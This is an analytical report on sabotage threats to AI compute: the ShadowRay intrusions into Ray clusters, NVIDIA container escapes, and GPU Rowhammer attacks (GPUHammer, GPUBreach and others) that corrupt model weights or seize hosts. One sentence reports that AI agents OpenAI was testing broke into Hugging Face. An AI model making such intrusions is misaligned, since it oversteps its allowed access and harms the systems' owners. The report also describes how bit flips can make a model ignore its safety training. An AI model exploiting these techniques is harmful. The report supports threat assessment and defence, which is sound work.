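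However, sabotage can be worth trying even if it deters no one. According to Zero Day, fast16 and Stuxnet were meant to slow Iran down until it returned to negotiations. An unreliable attack can serve that purpose even if the victim recovers, as long as recovery takes time. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about success are therefore a strong argument against a stable standoff but a much weaker one against an occasional attempt. Their point about retaliation applies to both, although the risk is lower if the victim mistakes the attack for a run of bad luck.

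Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at current capability levels, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and weapons development does not yet depend on AI. They note that states have mostly reserved sabotage for military technology and critical infrastructure, and they think AI could plausibly soon belong to both. fast16 fits that pattern if Symantec is right about the target, since the attackers interfered with the software only when it was used for nuclear weapons work. By that reasoning, a training run for a military model is at greater risk than one for a consumer chatbot, even on an identical cluster. The distinction may be hard to maintain for general-purpose models, which a developer can sell to both an army and the public.

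## Intrusions into AI clusters: ShadowRay and container escapes

Since 2023, outsiders have run their own programs on hundreds of AI clusters, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. They got in through Ray, a program that distributes AI work across servers, because it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the internet. Researchers at the security company Wiz have twice shown how a program in a container could take control of its host through a flaw in NVIDIA's software. No models are known to have been damaged in either case, but an attacker would have had enough access to damage them.

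### A job service without a login

Ray is open-source software that runs a Python program across many servers. Developers use it to train, adjust and serve models, including models too large for one machine. According to Oligo Security, which sells tools that protect software while it runs, Ray's maintainer Anyscale lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users.

Each Ray cluster has a dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. The dashboard's interface for submitting jobs did not check who was submitting them. Whoever installed Ray had to add that check. Without it, anyone who could reach the dashboard could run any command on the cluster.

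This does little harm if only trusted people can reach the dashboard. But Oligo Security found that installation templates and Ray's own guide for Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many servers) set the dashboard to accept connections from any network. That could include the whole internet, depending on the rest of the setup.

### What the first intruders did

Oligo Security disclosed the intrusions in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. The earliest trace Oligo found was a command dated 5 September 2023 that gave an outsider remote control of a Ray cluster, about two months before the weakness became public. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and names education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. The entry cites Oligo's findings, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

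The company reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each of which contains many servers. Its estimate that the machines and computing power were worth almost a billion dollars is much less certain, because it did not show its calculation. It noted that Amazon's cloud service charged up to $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. At that price, renting fewer than 1,200 machines for a year would cost a billion dollars. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the victims lost or the intruders earned.

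Most of the clusters that Oligo Security identified already contained mining programs or reverse shells, which let an outsider run commands on the machine. Some of the mining programs ran only in memory, so a scan of the disk would have missed them. The intruders also copied files of encrypted passwords and tried to gain root access. On many clusters, Ray was already running as root, so they would have had that access from the start.

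The machines held passwords and access keys for databases, cloud accounts, payment services and company chat. Some keys were for accounts on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, and could be used to replace existing models there. Apart from the password files, the report mostly shows that the intruders could access these credentials, not that anyone used them.

### The second campaign

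In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that a different group had been using the same weakness, possibly since September 2024. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. That total includes decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers, so it is not a count of victims. The report confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised and did not say how many.

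The new group used Ray's own scheduler to start its program on every server in a cluster, so it needed only one open dashboard to reach them all. One cluster it took over had more than a thousand servers, about 60 per cent of them at full processor load, and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Elsewhere, the group could reach a network drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

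Some of the mining was well hidden. The group's program measured a cluster's processors and GPUs and took only 60 per cent of them, and its processes ran under the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity although 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use, which Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute to a hidden miner.

The group also competed with other criminals for the same machines. Its scripts stopped rival miners, and some stopped any process other than the group's own that used more than 25 per cent of a processor. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the competing groups often shut down the victims' legitimate work as well. They give no example of a training run that failed this way, but a long job is the kind of process this rule would stop. Any victim this happened to lost computing time to attackers with no interest in the model.

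GitLab, the code-sharing site from which the group distributed its malware, removed the group's account on 5 November. Five days later the group was using GitHub, and when GitHub blocked its account on 17 November, it opened a new one within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that much of the operation was automated. They also think a language model wrote some of the code, because it was full of explanatory comments that a criminal would be unlikely to write. People presumably still chose the purpose of that campaign, but AI agents can also be the intruders. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

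### Flaw or deployment error

Three groups of researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1, as TechTarget reports, but called the fifth, the missing login (CVE-2023-48022), a feature. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, Anyscale described the missing login as "a long-standing design decision" and said it intended to offer authentication in a future version as an extra layer of defence.

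Anyscale's position has some merit. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users give it, and its documentation says that operators must secure the network around it. Adding a login in a hurry could also have broken existing installations. On this view, the victims were at fault for putting an internal tool on the public internet.

Oligo Security objected that many operators could not have known they were making a mistake. The industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the job interface, and the official guide encouraged the risky setting. The weakness had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the catalogue marked it as disputed because Anyscale contested it, so many automated scanners skipped it. Google's database of open-source flaws did not list it.

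By November 2025 that database listed it, and Anyscale had published a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. But according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, there was still no version to upgrade to, so an operator who installed every update could remain exposed. The number of open servers had also grown enormously. Part of that growth must reflect Ray's popularity and the decoys, but it still suggests that a warning in the documentation is not enough. Whoever was at fault, either a required login or a firewall would have stopped intruders who had no credentials.

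Attackers have since exploited a second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which lets them inject their own code. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using the software.

### Two ways out of a container

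An intruder whose code runs in a container normally still has to break out of it to reach the host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which comes preinstalled on many AI platforms, gives containers access to the host's GPUs. To do this, part of the toolkit runs with the host's privileges while the container is starting, before the container's restrictions are all in place. If the container's contents can influence the toolkit during startup, they can affect the host.

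Wiz found the first such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. The toolkit checked certain files in the container before using them, and a malicious container could change what those files referred to between the two steps. The toolkit then gave the container read-only access to the host's entire file system, which was enough for the researchers to reach Docker's background service and, through it, gain root. A malicious container could read the host's files even under gVisor, Google's stricter system for isolating containers, although the last step to root did not work unchanged on every version of Linux.

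The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. One of the toolkit's privileged programs inherited settings from the container image, the stored package from which a container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows that an image could use these settings to make the program run the image's code as root on the host. The exploit needed only a three-line build file and a small program.

Both attacks only require getting a malicious image to run on the server, which doesn't have to be open to the internet. Customers of a cloud service that accepts their containers can run one directly, as can employees who are allowed to start containers on a company's shared cluster. Someone without an account could tamper with an image in a repository or persuade a developer to download a malicious one. The flaws are therefore as useful to insiders as to intruders, whereas the open Ray dashboards mainly helped people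 who had no other access.

### Severity, reach and repairs

CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024), from the computer security team of the EU institutions, rates the first flaw 9.0 out of 10 (critical). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 8.3 (high). The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.16.1. Wiz reported it on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September.

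That repair was incomplete. NVIDIA's security team found that the flaw could still be exploited, and the remaining gap is tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 had fixed both vulnerabilities. Operators who had promptly installed the first update were therefore still vulnerable, probably without knowing it.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's notice about the second flaw. NVIDIA also rated this flaw 9.0 and listed all versions up to 1.17.7 as affected. Wiz had reported it at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the notice on 15 July, giving version 1.17.8 as the fix. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the start-up step that contained the flaw.

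The GPU Operator is an NVIDIA tool that installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the Operator as vulnerable, but NVIDIA lists it as the fixed version. NVIDIA is probably right, since Wiz's instructions offer a workaround only for versions before 25.3.1.

The Container Device Interface, a newer way of connecting GPUs to containers, was immune to the first flaw but vulnerable to the second in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. An operator who had adopted it for safety could therefore still have been exposed.

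The number of organisations at risk is less clear. In the headline of its first article, Wiz put the share of cloud environments affected at over 35 per cent, but the article doesn't explain how Wiz counted them. Having the toolkit installed also doesn't necessarily leave an organisation open to attack, because a company that runs only its own images is a much harder target than a service that runs its customers' images. More worryingly, Wiz later identified several cloud providers, which it does not name, on whose systems the first flaw worked. In some cases the flaw was enough to take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers.

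No source here describes a criminal attack through either flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the catalogue entry for the second flaw, includes a CISA assessment dated 18 July 2025 that lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". CISA made the assessment a day after Wiz published the method, so it cannot rule out later attacks.

### Why the same access would allow sabotage

After taking over a host through the first flaw, Wiz's researchers could debug the programs running on it. A debugger can pause a program and change values in its memory without changing the program's file. Wiz does not report doing this to a model, but an attack on a running job would need this kind of access. NVIDIA's notice on the second flaw lists data tampering and denial of service among the possible consequences. In 2026, researchers also reached the host through GPU memory rather than through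 a container.

The Ray intruders could have interfered with models without a container escape. They could submit jobs just as the cluster's owner did, and on many clusters those jobs ran as root. Oligo Security writes that an attacker could have reduced a model's accuracy, tampered with it during training or altered its answers to users, but it presents no evidence that anyone did. The simplest methods would have been to edit a training script or replace a checkpoint. The ByteDance intern's former colleagues accuse him of tampering with stored weights and code in similar ways.

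Criminals had little reason to sabotage models. Cryptocurrency mining earns money for as long as it runs, while damaging a model earns nothing unless somebody has ordered the damage or the victim can be blackmailed. The lack of reported sabotage therefore reflects the intruders' aims at least as much as any difficulty in carrying it out. It is also weak evidence that no sabotage took place, because a single altered file is harder to notice than the heavy machine use that mining causes.

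Some machines had been compromised for at least seven months, which gave the Ray intruders time to learn which jobs mattered. The dashboard displayed past and current jobs with their error messages, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw the second group use those messages to correct its own failed programs. A saboteur could have learned much about the victim's work from the same dashboard.

None of the known victims is a frontier developer's training cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the owners of the open servers as start-ups, research laboratories and users of cloud-hosted AI systems, and a large developer can use Ray without exposing its dashboards to the internet. Container escapes are also less useful against a large training run, which seldom shares its servers. They could still help an attacker who gains root on a server before the run starts and leaves a program there that waits for it, as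 fast16's driver waited for the engineers' software. Neither ShadowRay nor Wiz's experiments tested whether such a program would survive when the server is prepared for a new job.

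## GPUHammer: damaging a model by flipping bits in GPU memory

Researchers at the University of Toronto have ruined the accuracy of AI models by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory, using a program that had no permission to write there. The attack in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) altered only the weights in the working copy and left the models' files and code alone. Nobody is known to have done this in the ByteDance or fast16 cases. The attack required neither administrator rights nor a container escape. But the researchers tested it on small image classifiers, on a workstation card with error correction switched off, and those conditions are rare in clusters that train frontier models.

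### How reading one row disturbs another

A GPU's main memory, like a PC's, holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory must refresh every cell many times a second by reading it and writing the value back. On the card that Lin and colleagues attacked, a full round of refreshes takes about 22 milliseconds.

The cells lie in rows, and to read any of them the chip must open the whole row, copy its contents into a buffer and later close it. Each opening slightly disturbs the rows nearby, whose cells lose a little extra charge. This normally does no harm because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program makes the chip open the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads the opposite value. The refresh then writes the wrong value back as if it were correct.

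Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in PC memory since 2014. It has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. According to measurements that Lin and colleagues cite, a flip took about 139,000 openings in DDR3, an older generation of PC memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 in a low-power type. The weakest cell they found on their GPU flipped after about 12,300 openings.

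Rowhammer gets around memory protection because the hardware checks only whether the address a program asks to read or write belongs to that program. An attacking program reads only its own memory, so every request passes the check. Those reads flip bits in a neighbouring row of the chip, which may hold another program's data. The attacking program never writes to that row, so the driver has no forbidden write to block or record.

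As a partial defence, many memory chips track which rows are opened unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. The GPU memory in the Toronto experiment appears to have such a defence, but the attack bypassed it. GPU memory had also looked like a harder target than PC memory because it takes up to four times as long to respond to a request and refreshes more often, which leaves less time to flip bits.

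### What one bit does to a weight

The harm depends mostly on which bit of a weight changes. Many models store their weights in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number: 1 for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. It works like scientific notation in base 2. Except for extremely small numbers and a few special codes, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024).

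A weight of 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2^−5, so its exponent field holds 10, or 01010 in binary. Setting the top exponent bit turns 01010 into 11010, which is 26. The weight becomes about 1.6 × 2^11, or 3,277, which is 65,536 times its original value. Setting the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight by only 2^−15, or about 0.00003.

A model calculates each intermediate result by multiplying many inputs by their weights and adding up the products. If one weight is 3,277 and the others are around 0.05, that one product can outweigh all the others combined, and the error carries into every later step. Changing a weight by only 0.00003 has almost no effect on the sum.

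The direction of the flip also matters. In FP16, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and trained weights are usually much smaller than that. A memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 therefore rarely does harm in that position.

A bit flip has different effects in other number formats. BF16, which developers often use for large language models, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Setting its top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2^128, which turns 0.05 into a number with 38 digits. Calculations with such a number soon produce infinity or NaN ("not a number", which marks an invalid result). INT8, a more compact format, stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies a group of weights by a common scale. A flip cannot push an INT8 weight outside that range, so the error can be at most slightly larger than the largest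 weight in the group.

### The Toronto experiment

Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA GPUs. The RTX A6000 is a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and it has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The RTX 3080 they used was a laptop GPU, also with GDDR6. The A100 is a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. They attacked four banks (groups of memory rows) on each GPU. They flipped eight bits on the A6000, with at least one in every bank, and none on the other two GPUs.

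The researchers found eight flips in the four banks they searched. By their description the A6000 has between 192 and 384 banks, so they searched 1 to 2 per cent of its memory. If the rest were equally weak, the whole card would have several hundred vulnerable cells, but four banks on one card are too few to support that estimate with any confidence.

In *GDDRHammer*, which describes a later attack on the same type of memory, Hu, Brown and colleagues criticise the Toronto team for testing only one GPU. This is not quite fair, since the team tested three and found flips on one. Lin and colleagues explain that a PC's memory modules are easy to swap for testing, whereas a GPU's memory is soldered in, so every further test may need another card worth thousands of dollars.

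The researchers attacked five well-known image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. All five sort photographs into 1,000 categories and used FP16 weights. The researchers tried four of the eight flips, one at a time, each changing a 0 into a 1. Two of the flips affected the top exponent bit of a weight, and the other two affected fraction bits.

One of the harmful flips cut average top-1 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the model's first choice is right) from 71.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent, and the other cut it to 0.09 per cent. Picking a category at random would score 0.1 per cent. Either of the flips in fraction bits left the average at 71.24 per cent.

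Each of the five models lost more than 99 per cent of its original accuracy. The paper's abstract understates this damage by reporting accuracy drops of up to 80 per cent, because that figure is in percentage points. It refers to ResNet50, the most accurate of the five, which started at 80.26 per cent.

But these are the worst results over 50 attempts. Before each attempt, the researchers shifted the model in memory by a random distance so that the flip hit a different weight. The 50 attempts took about half an hour per model, though fewer were usually enough. For one of the harmful flips, the worst loss so far, averaged over the five models, was 20 per cent of the original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 per cent after eight. An attacker who can make eight attempts is therefore likely to succeed, though a single attempt may well achieve little.

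A real attacker might not get eight attempts. The weak cell is fixed in place, so the model has to move in memory before an attacker can target a different weight. In the laboratory, the researchers could move it as often as they liked. A service that loads its model once and keeps it in memory for weeks would presumably give an attacker far fewer chances than one that unloads idle models and reloads them on request.

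The attack also failed to do serious damage to models with 32-bit weights. None of the flips matched the position of the top exponent bit in that format, although Lin and colleagues expect that searching more banks would reveal some that do.

### What the attacker and the operator have to supply

A GPUHammer attacker needs only permission to run code on the GPU. An ordinary account on a shared research cluster is enough, whether it belongs to an intern or to an intruder with the intern's password, and so is a paying customer's account on a cloud service that shares GPUs between customers. By contrast, fast16 had to install a driver, which takes administrator rights, and Wiz's container attacks ended with root access to the host.

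The remaining conditions depend on how the operator has set up the machine. The attacker and victim must have data in the same memory bank at the same time, which GPU time-sharing makes possible because one program's data can stay in memory while another takes its turn. On the systems that Lin and colleagues describe, a turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, about eleven times as long as a round of refreshes, which gives an attacker enough time. Dividing the GPU's memory between users in hardware would keep their data apart and prevent the attack.

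The attack also requires ECC to be off, because each of the eight flips changed a single bit, which ECC would have repaired. ECC is optional on the A6000 and is off on many systems because it takes up memory and slows the card. Amazon and Google let cloud customers disable it on the machines they rent.

Finally, the victim's weights have to occupy one of the few weak cells. The Toronto attack relied on RAPIDS Memory Manager, a memory allocator (software that assigns parts of memory to programs) that is popular in machine learning for its speed. It reassigns freed memory immediately, so an attacker can predict where the next program's data will go. NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory. The attack may also work with that allocator, but the researchers did not test it.

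Nobody has published a count of the systems that meet all these conditions, but operators of academic clusters take the risk seriously. OSG (2026), a consortium through which American research institutions share computing power, advises its members to deal first with shared GPUs, GDDR6 cards and systems on which users can run any GPU code. A typical university cluster could have all three. When the attack became public in July 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was actively exploiting it.

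Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025, and then to the large cloud providers. NVIDIA confirmed it and advised customers to switch ECC on. The company added that the risk varies with the memory chip, platform, design and system settings (The Hacker News, 2025). This is consistent with the experiment, in which two of the three GPUs showed no flips, but it doesn't help an owner find out whether a particular card is vulnerable.

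ECC repairs the flips but doesn't remove their cause. The researchers say that manufacturers would have to redesign the memory to do that, for example so that it counts how often each row opens. In the meantime, the driver could place data differently on every run, or the allocator could delay reusing freed memory. Both would make it harder to steer a victim's weights onto a weak cell, but would reduce speed or use more memory. The advice to rely on ECC is also weaker now, because *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later attack by a team that includes all three GPUHammer researchers, produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and got past ECC.

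### Why a frontier training run is a different target

An attacker can use Rowhammer to corrupt a model's weights by disturbing the memory rows beside them. This is useful to someone who can run code on the same GPU as a training job but can't access the job itself. Frontier training jobs seldom share GPUs, so attackers are rarely in this position. On a dedicated cluster, all code on the GPUs belongs to the job or to the people who run the servers, and anyone who can run such code has easier and more precise ways to change the weights.

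Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and its successor, the H100, also use a different type of memory, HBM, and the A100 showed no flips. Lin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. HBM has a different internal structure, so its cells may tolerate more row openings before flipping, and its built-in defence may detect the access patterns they tried. HBM also has error correction inside the chip, which can repair a single flip before it is visible from outside, so cells may have flipped without the experiment detecting it.

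A search of four banks on one type of HBM GPU is weak evidence that HBM is safe. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran et al., 2023) reports Rowhammer flips in six HBM2 chips, the generation before the A100's. The chips differed widely in how easily they flipped, and at least one had an undocumented defence. HBM is therefore vulnerable in principle, but the experiments used test boards, which give much more direct control over the memory than a program on a GPU has, so developing a working attack on a GPU may be difficult. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, writing in late 2026, nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer flips on a GPU with HBM. Nor has anybody done so on the A10 or the L4, two data-centre GPUs with GDDR6.

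Even if an attacker managed to flip a damaging bit during training, the operator would probably notice. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to calculations while training their model of 60 million weights. Flips in the highest exponent bits led to NaN, flips in slightly lower exponent bits raised the final loss, and flips in the fraction or sign made no noticeable difference. A loss of NaN is hard to overlook, and operators usually respond by going back to a checkpoint. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to cause delay, but they would have to do it repeatedly, and it would not leave the developer with a model that is secretly worse.

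Inference resembles the Toronto experiment more closely than training does, because the small services that share GPUs often run on cheaper cards with GDDR6 memory. A company that trains its largest model on dedicated servers may still run a spam filter or a small internal chatbot on a shared card.

### One flip among billions of weights

The classifiers in the Toronto experiment have at most about 140 million weights, while even a small language model today has billions. Corrupting one randomly chosen weight usually matters less in a larger model, but flipping certain single bits can disable an entire language model.

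The most drastic results come from studies that let the attacker choose the bit. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports simulations in which one flip reduced the accuracy of several language models to almost zero. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) reports that after one flip Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, scored zero on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia, in both BF16 and INT8. Qwen3-8B fell to 2 per cent or less on all three tests in BF16. In INT8 it still answered 29 per cent of the trivia questions correctly, although the paper's text says that all its scores dropped to nearly zero. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights needed two flips. The two papers share their authors and method, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

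*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that a single flipped bit is much more likely to damage some language models than others. The team simulated 320 flips, one at a time, on each of three models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model's predictions leave open, so lower is better. The undisturbed models scored between 8 and 14. A single flip raised perplexity to 1,000 or more in 69 of the 320 cases on Llama-2-7B, 58 on Mistral-7B and 3 on Gemma-2-2B. Existing methods had selected all of these bits as likely to cause damage, so the share among random bits would be far smaller. Gemma was damaged least often, although it is the smallest of the three. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because models differ in their few unusually large internal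 values, but they have not tested this.

Random bit flips seldom do much damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 simulated trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights, in which three of every 10,000 bits were flipped at random, or well over 100,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials and rose above 100 in only 26. In the worst trial it reached 6,442, and the researchers found that just one of the flipped bits could be enough to reproduce such a collapse.

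Larger models also tolerate more flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that 5,000 flips reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights to about 5 per cent, while one with 70 billion kept 58 per cent. Part of the difference is dilution, since the larger model has almost fifty times as many weights. The 5,000 flips are also more than 600 times the number that GPUHammer found.

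The position of the flipped bit matters in language models much as it does in image classifiers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), researchers injected errors at different bit positions in the calculations of running language models. When the model Phi answered yes-or-no questions in FP16, flips in the top exponent bit cut its accuracy to 63 per cent, while flips in any other position left it between 80 and 93 per cent. The researchers found BF16 more fragile than FP16 because its larger exponent magnifies the error.

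### Damage that shows and damage that doesn't

A bit flip that wrecks a language model is usually easy to notice. In the most damaging group of flips that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B, 60 of the 64 made the model respond to at least 90% of multiple-choice questions with something other than one of the four answer letters, often just a line break. The first user to see such output would complain and the operator would reload the model, so this kind of attack causes an outage rather than a lasting loss of quality.

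Damage that is harder to notice takes more flips or does less harm. *TFL* includes results for SilentStriker, an attack that uses 50 flips to make a model give wrong answers in fluent language. After the attack, Llama 3.1 scored between 0 and 13 per cent on the three tests. A user who reads a single answer might not notice anything, but an operator who runs a few dozen test questions would. The flips in cached data that Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated are harder to detect but spoil only a small share of the answers.

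Some flips waste computing power instead of spoiling answers. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that one to four flips made several language models keep writing until they reached their length limit on more than 90 per cent of requests. One version of Llama 3 did so on all 100 test requests, producing 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. A service that normally gives short answers would become much slower and more expensive, and its operator might first suspect the software or unusual demand.

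### Simulated and physical flips

Most of these results, including those from Wang and colleagues, Yamamoto and Matsuura, and *Rotated Robustness*, come from using software to flip a bit deliberately. This method measures the damage but not how hard it would be for an attacker to cause it. Wang and colleagues state that they did not consider how an attacker would produce the flip.

Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on real hardware, but on the main memory of an old PC rather than a GPU's memory. They found about 5.5 million bits they could flip, compared with the eight found on the A6000. The PC had 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory, half of what a model with 8 billion weights needs in BF16, so their accuracy figures for that format are very unlikely to come from running complete models on it.

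At least two attacks have physically flipped bits in a language model's data in GPU memory, and Yamamoto and Matsuura mention both in their review of earlier work. PrisonBreak used bit flips to make a model ignore its safety training. CacheTrap flipped a bit on an A6000, in the data that a model stores temporarily for a single request, to trigger behaviour that served the attacker. Both are closer to subversion than to sabotage, but they show that an attacker can physically alter a language model's data on a GPU. The remaining doubt about sabotage is therefore more about how precisely an attacker can target the flips than about whether such an attack is possible.

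Flipping a specific bit is hard in practice. A model with 8 billion weights in BF16 consists of 128 billion bits, and a simulation can flip whichever one does the most harm. A real attacker can flip only the weak cells on one particular card, each of which has a fixed position and usually flips in only one direction. With eight such cells, a chosen bit is very unlikely to lie on one of them unless the attacker can precisely control where the model is loaded. Crude damage requires less luck because corrupting any of many different weights is enough, as with the image classifiers. Attacks that produce thousands of flips would give an attacker far more cells to choose from, which would make the targeted flips used in simulations more realistic.

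## The GPU memory attacks of 2026: taking over the host and defeating error correction

Four attacks published in 2026 used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole server, starting from an unprivileged program. GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach became public in April and worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. GPUThor followed in August and also worked with ECC on, though only on one card. GPUHammer could damage only weights that happened to lie on a weak memory cell, whereas someone who controls all of a GPU's memory can change any part of a model running there. All four 2026 attacks ran on desktop or workstation cards with GDDR6, a different type of memory than frontier training GPUs use.

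### How one wrong bit can open the rest of memory

A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical addresses in the memory chips before it fetches the data. Memory is divided into blocks called pages, which hold 4 kilobytes, 64 kilobytes or 2 megabytes on NVIDIA GPUs. The driver keeps a page table that maps each of the program's virtual pages to a physical page. Each entry also records whether the program may write to the page and whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's.

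Page tables keep programs apart by limiting each program to the pages that its own table lists. But the hardware follows an entry without checking that it still contains what the driver wrote. Suppose an entry points to physical page 5,000, which is 1001110001000 in binary. If the zero in the 1,024s place flips to a one, the entry points to page 6,024 instead. With 4-kilobyte pages, the program now reads and writes memory 4 megabytes away from its own, which may belong to somebody else. The hardware reports no violation, because the program uses only addresses that its table allows.

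The damage is far greater if the wrong page holds part of a page table. The program can then edit the entries to point at any page, which lets it read or write the GPU's entire memory. Attackers have corrupted page tables in PC memory this way since at least 2015. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can corrupt those tables too.

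This removes the main practical limit on GPUHammer. An attacker needs a weak memory cell only for the first bit flip, which corrupts a page table, and can then write to any address. In principle, the attacker could then disable a language model by changing one carefully chosen bit, as Guo and colleagues did in simulation, without any further use of Rowhammer.

### Three attacks in April 2026

GDDRHammer tested 25 GPUs from two NVIDIA generations and produced bit flips on nearly all of the RTX A6000 cards among them, showing that GPUHammer had not merely found one bad card. It averaged 129 flips per memory bank, compared with two for GPUHammer. More flips help an attacker because only those at certain positions in a page table entry are useful, and GPUHammer had needed about 30 hours to find its eight flips. The attack ultimately gave read and write access to all of the host's memory.

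Wan, Guo and colleagues showed in *GeForge* that the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, is also vulnerable. They corrupted the page directory, a higher level of the same structure that points to the page tables, and obtained root on the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000. The A6000 count is much higher than GPUHammer's eight, but probably only because the GeForge team searched more memory. *GPUThor* puts GeForge's yield on the A6000 at 2.2 flips per bank.

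GPUBreach came from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer. It also gave an ordinary user root access on a host with an A6000, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach.

| Attack | Cards | ECC | IOMMU | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | off | off | read and write access to all memory |
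| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | off | off | root |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | off | on | root |

Some press accounts confused the IOMMU condition. Tom's Hardware wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", although the attack requires the IOMMU to be disabled. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website that presents GDDRHammer and GeForge, says that GeForge reaches the host's memory when the IOMMU is disabled, and *GPUThor* classifies GDDRHammer the same way. The Hacker News (2026) correctly identified GPUBreach as the attack that does not require the IOMMU to be disabled.

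An attacker may easily find a host with its IOMMU disabled, which *GPUThor* describes as a common default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. ECC is often off as well. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on uses 6.25 per cent of the card's memory and slows the card by up to 10 per cent.

### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

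The IOMMU worked as intended in the GPUBreach experiments. But the driver has to open some of the host's memory to the GPU so that the host and the card can exchange messages, and NVIDIA's driver relied on what the card wrote there. An attacker who controlled the card could therefore exploit flaws in how the driver handled these messages to gain root access. Lin and colleagues confirmed that this last stage worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

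The team also tried the last stage on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a data-centre card. Neither card had shown any real bit flips, so the team simulated them in software. These tests show that the driver flaws do not depend on the GPU model, but not that an L4 can be attacked in practice.

A corrected driver could close this route to the host. It would not prevent the bit flips, and an attacker could still reach everything in the GPU's own memory. The team suggests that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted and keep page tables well away from users' data.

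GPUBreach also depends on unified virtual memory, which lets programs on the host and the GPU use the same addresses. Most systems support this feature, but some setups that divide a GPU between virtual machines disable it. The team lists the effect of Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, as unknown. A takeover also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which an attentive operator might notice, but the host keeps running and the attacker keeps root access.

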